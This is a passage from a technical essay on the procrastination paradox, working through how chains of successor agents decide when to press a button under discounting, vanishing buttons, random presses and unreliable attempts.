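A continuous payoff always implies a time after which the whole remaining future counts for very little. If each step of the civilization's existence is worth γ = 0.99 times the one before, the first 459 steps contain 99 per cent of the total value. With γ = 0.999999, reaching 99 per cent takes about 4.6 million steps, but the agent would still give up everything after that for an immediate gain of slightly more than 1 per cent of the total. Moving γ closer to 1 also brings back long delays. With γ = 0.999999 and ε = 0.01, an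 agent is willing to wait about 10,000 steps for a press that is certain to happen.

### Successors that can fail

The agents discussed so far always get another turn and always follow their rule. Real successors may fail to do either, and the effect on procrastination depends on how they fail.

**A button that may vanish.** Suppose that before each later turn there is a 1 per cent chance that the button disappears for good. An agent that is certain its successor will press if the button is still there expects 0.99 from waiting. If the penalty is below 0.01, it presses at once. The arithmetic is the same as for discounting with γ = 0.99, and the chance that the button is still there after 500 steps is about 0.7 per cent. But the agent cares about a late press as much as an early one, and presses at once because the button may disappear, so Taylor's question isn't a problem here.

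The risk has to persist, however. Suppose the chance that the button vanishes just before agent n's turn is 1/n². If it is still there at agent 1,000's turn, the chance that it never vanishes is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. A reflective distribution can then again be confident that a nonstandard agent will press it, and with ε = 0.01, agent 1,000 and all later agents wait. By then the risk, which gave earlier agents a reason to hurry, is smaller than the penalty for pressing.

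Waiting is justified in a chain of agents that sometimes press the button at random. If each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident, the chance that none of the next 500 agents will press it is about 0.7 per cent. Even 459 successors are enough to reach the 0.99 probability of a press that an agent requires.

This no longer holds if the button can vanish. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of vanishing before each turn and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident. The chance that an accidental press comes first is then only about one half. An agent that left the button to such successors would have an expected utility of about 0.5, so it should press.

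Some models of planning build randomness into every decision. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected payoff and β is a rationality parameter. A higher β makes the agent choose the better action more reliably. If pressing is worth 0.99, waiting is worth 1 and β is 10, the agent presses with probability 1/(1 + e^0.1), or about 0.475. If β is 1,000, the probability falls to about one in 22,000. In both cases some agent eventually presses with probability 1, though in the second it takes about 22,000 turns on average.

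In the endless chain, the chance that a successor will fail to press gives an agent no good reason to hurry, because the next agent can still press the button and nothing is lost by the delay. In this model, the button gets pressed because each agent has a small chance of pressing even when its own estimate favors waiting.

Suppose instead that the agents follow their rule exactly, but each attempt to press fails 10 per cent of the time and reduces utility by 0.01 whether or not it works. In a chain that ends at agent 100, the calculation starts with that agent and works backwards.

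1. Agent 100 tries, since nobody else can, and succeeds with probability 0.9.
2. Agent 99 expects 0.9 from waiting. If it tries, the chance that it or agent 100 succeeds is 0.99, which leaves 0.98 after the cost. It tries.
3. Agent 98 expects 0.99 from waiting. If it tries, the chance of success rises to 0.999, which leaves 0.989. It waits, and so do all the agents before it.

The unreliable button brings the first attempt forward by only one turn. The chain fails 1 per cent of the time, although it would almost never fail if 101 agents tried. Each agent considers the penalty for its own attempt but not the penalties for others' attempts, so none of them finds a second spare attempt worthwhile.

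In the endless chain, agents that use a reflective distribution and the open-ended sentence still procrastinate when presses can fail. Let L(n) now mean that some later attempt succeeds, and let q be an agent's probability for L(n). The agent tries only if 0.9 + 0.1q − 0.01 is larger than q, which means q must be below about 0.989. If q were that low for one agent, it would be at least as low for every later agent, and by reflection P would be certain that all of them try. As long as P treats the failures as independent, the probability that the next k attempts all fail is 0.1 to the power k, which approaches 0 as k grows. P(L(n)) would then be 1, which contradicts q being below 0.989, so no agent ever tries.
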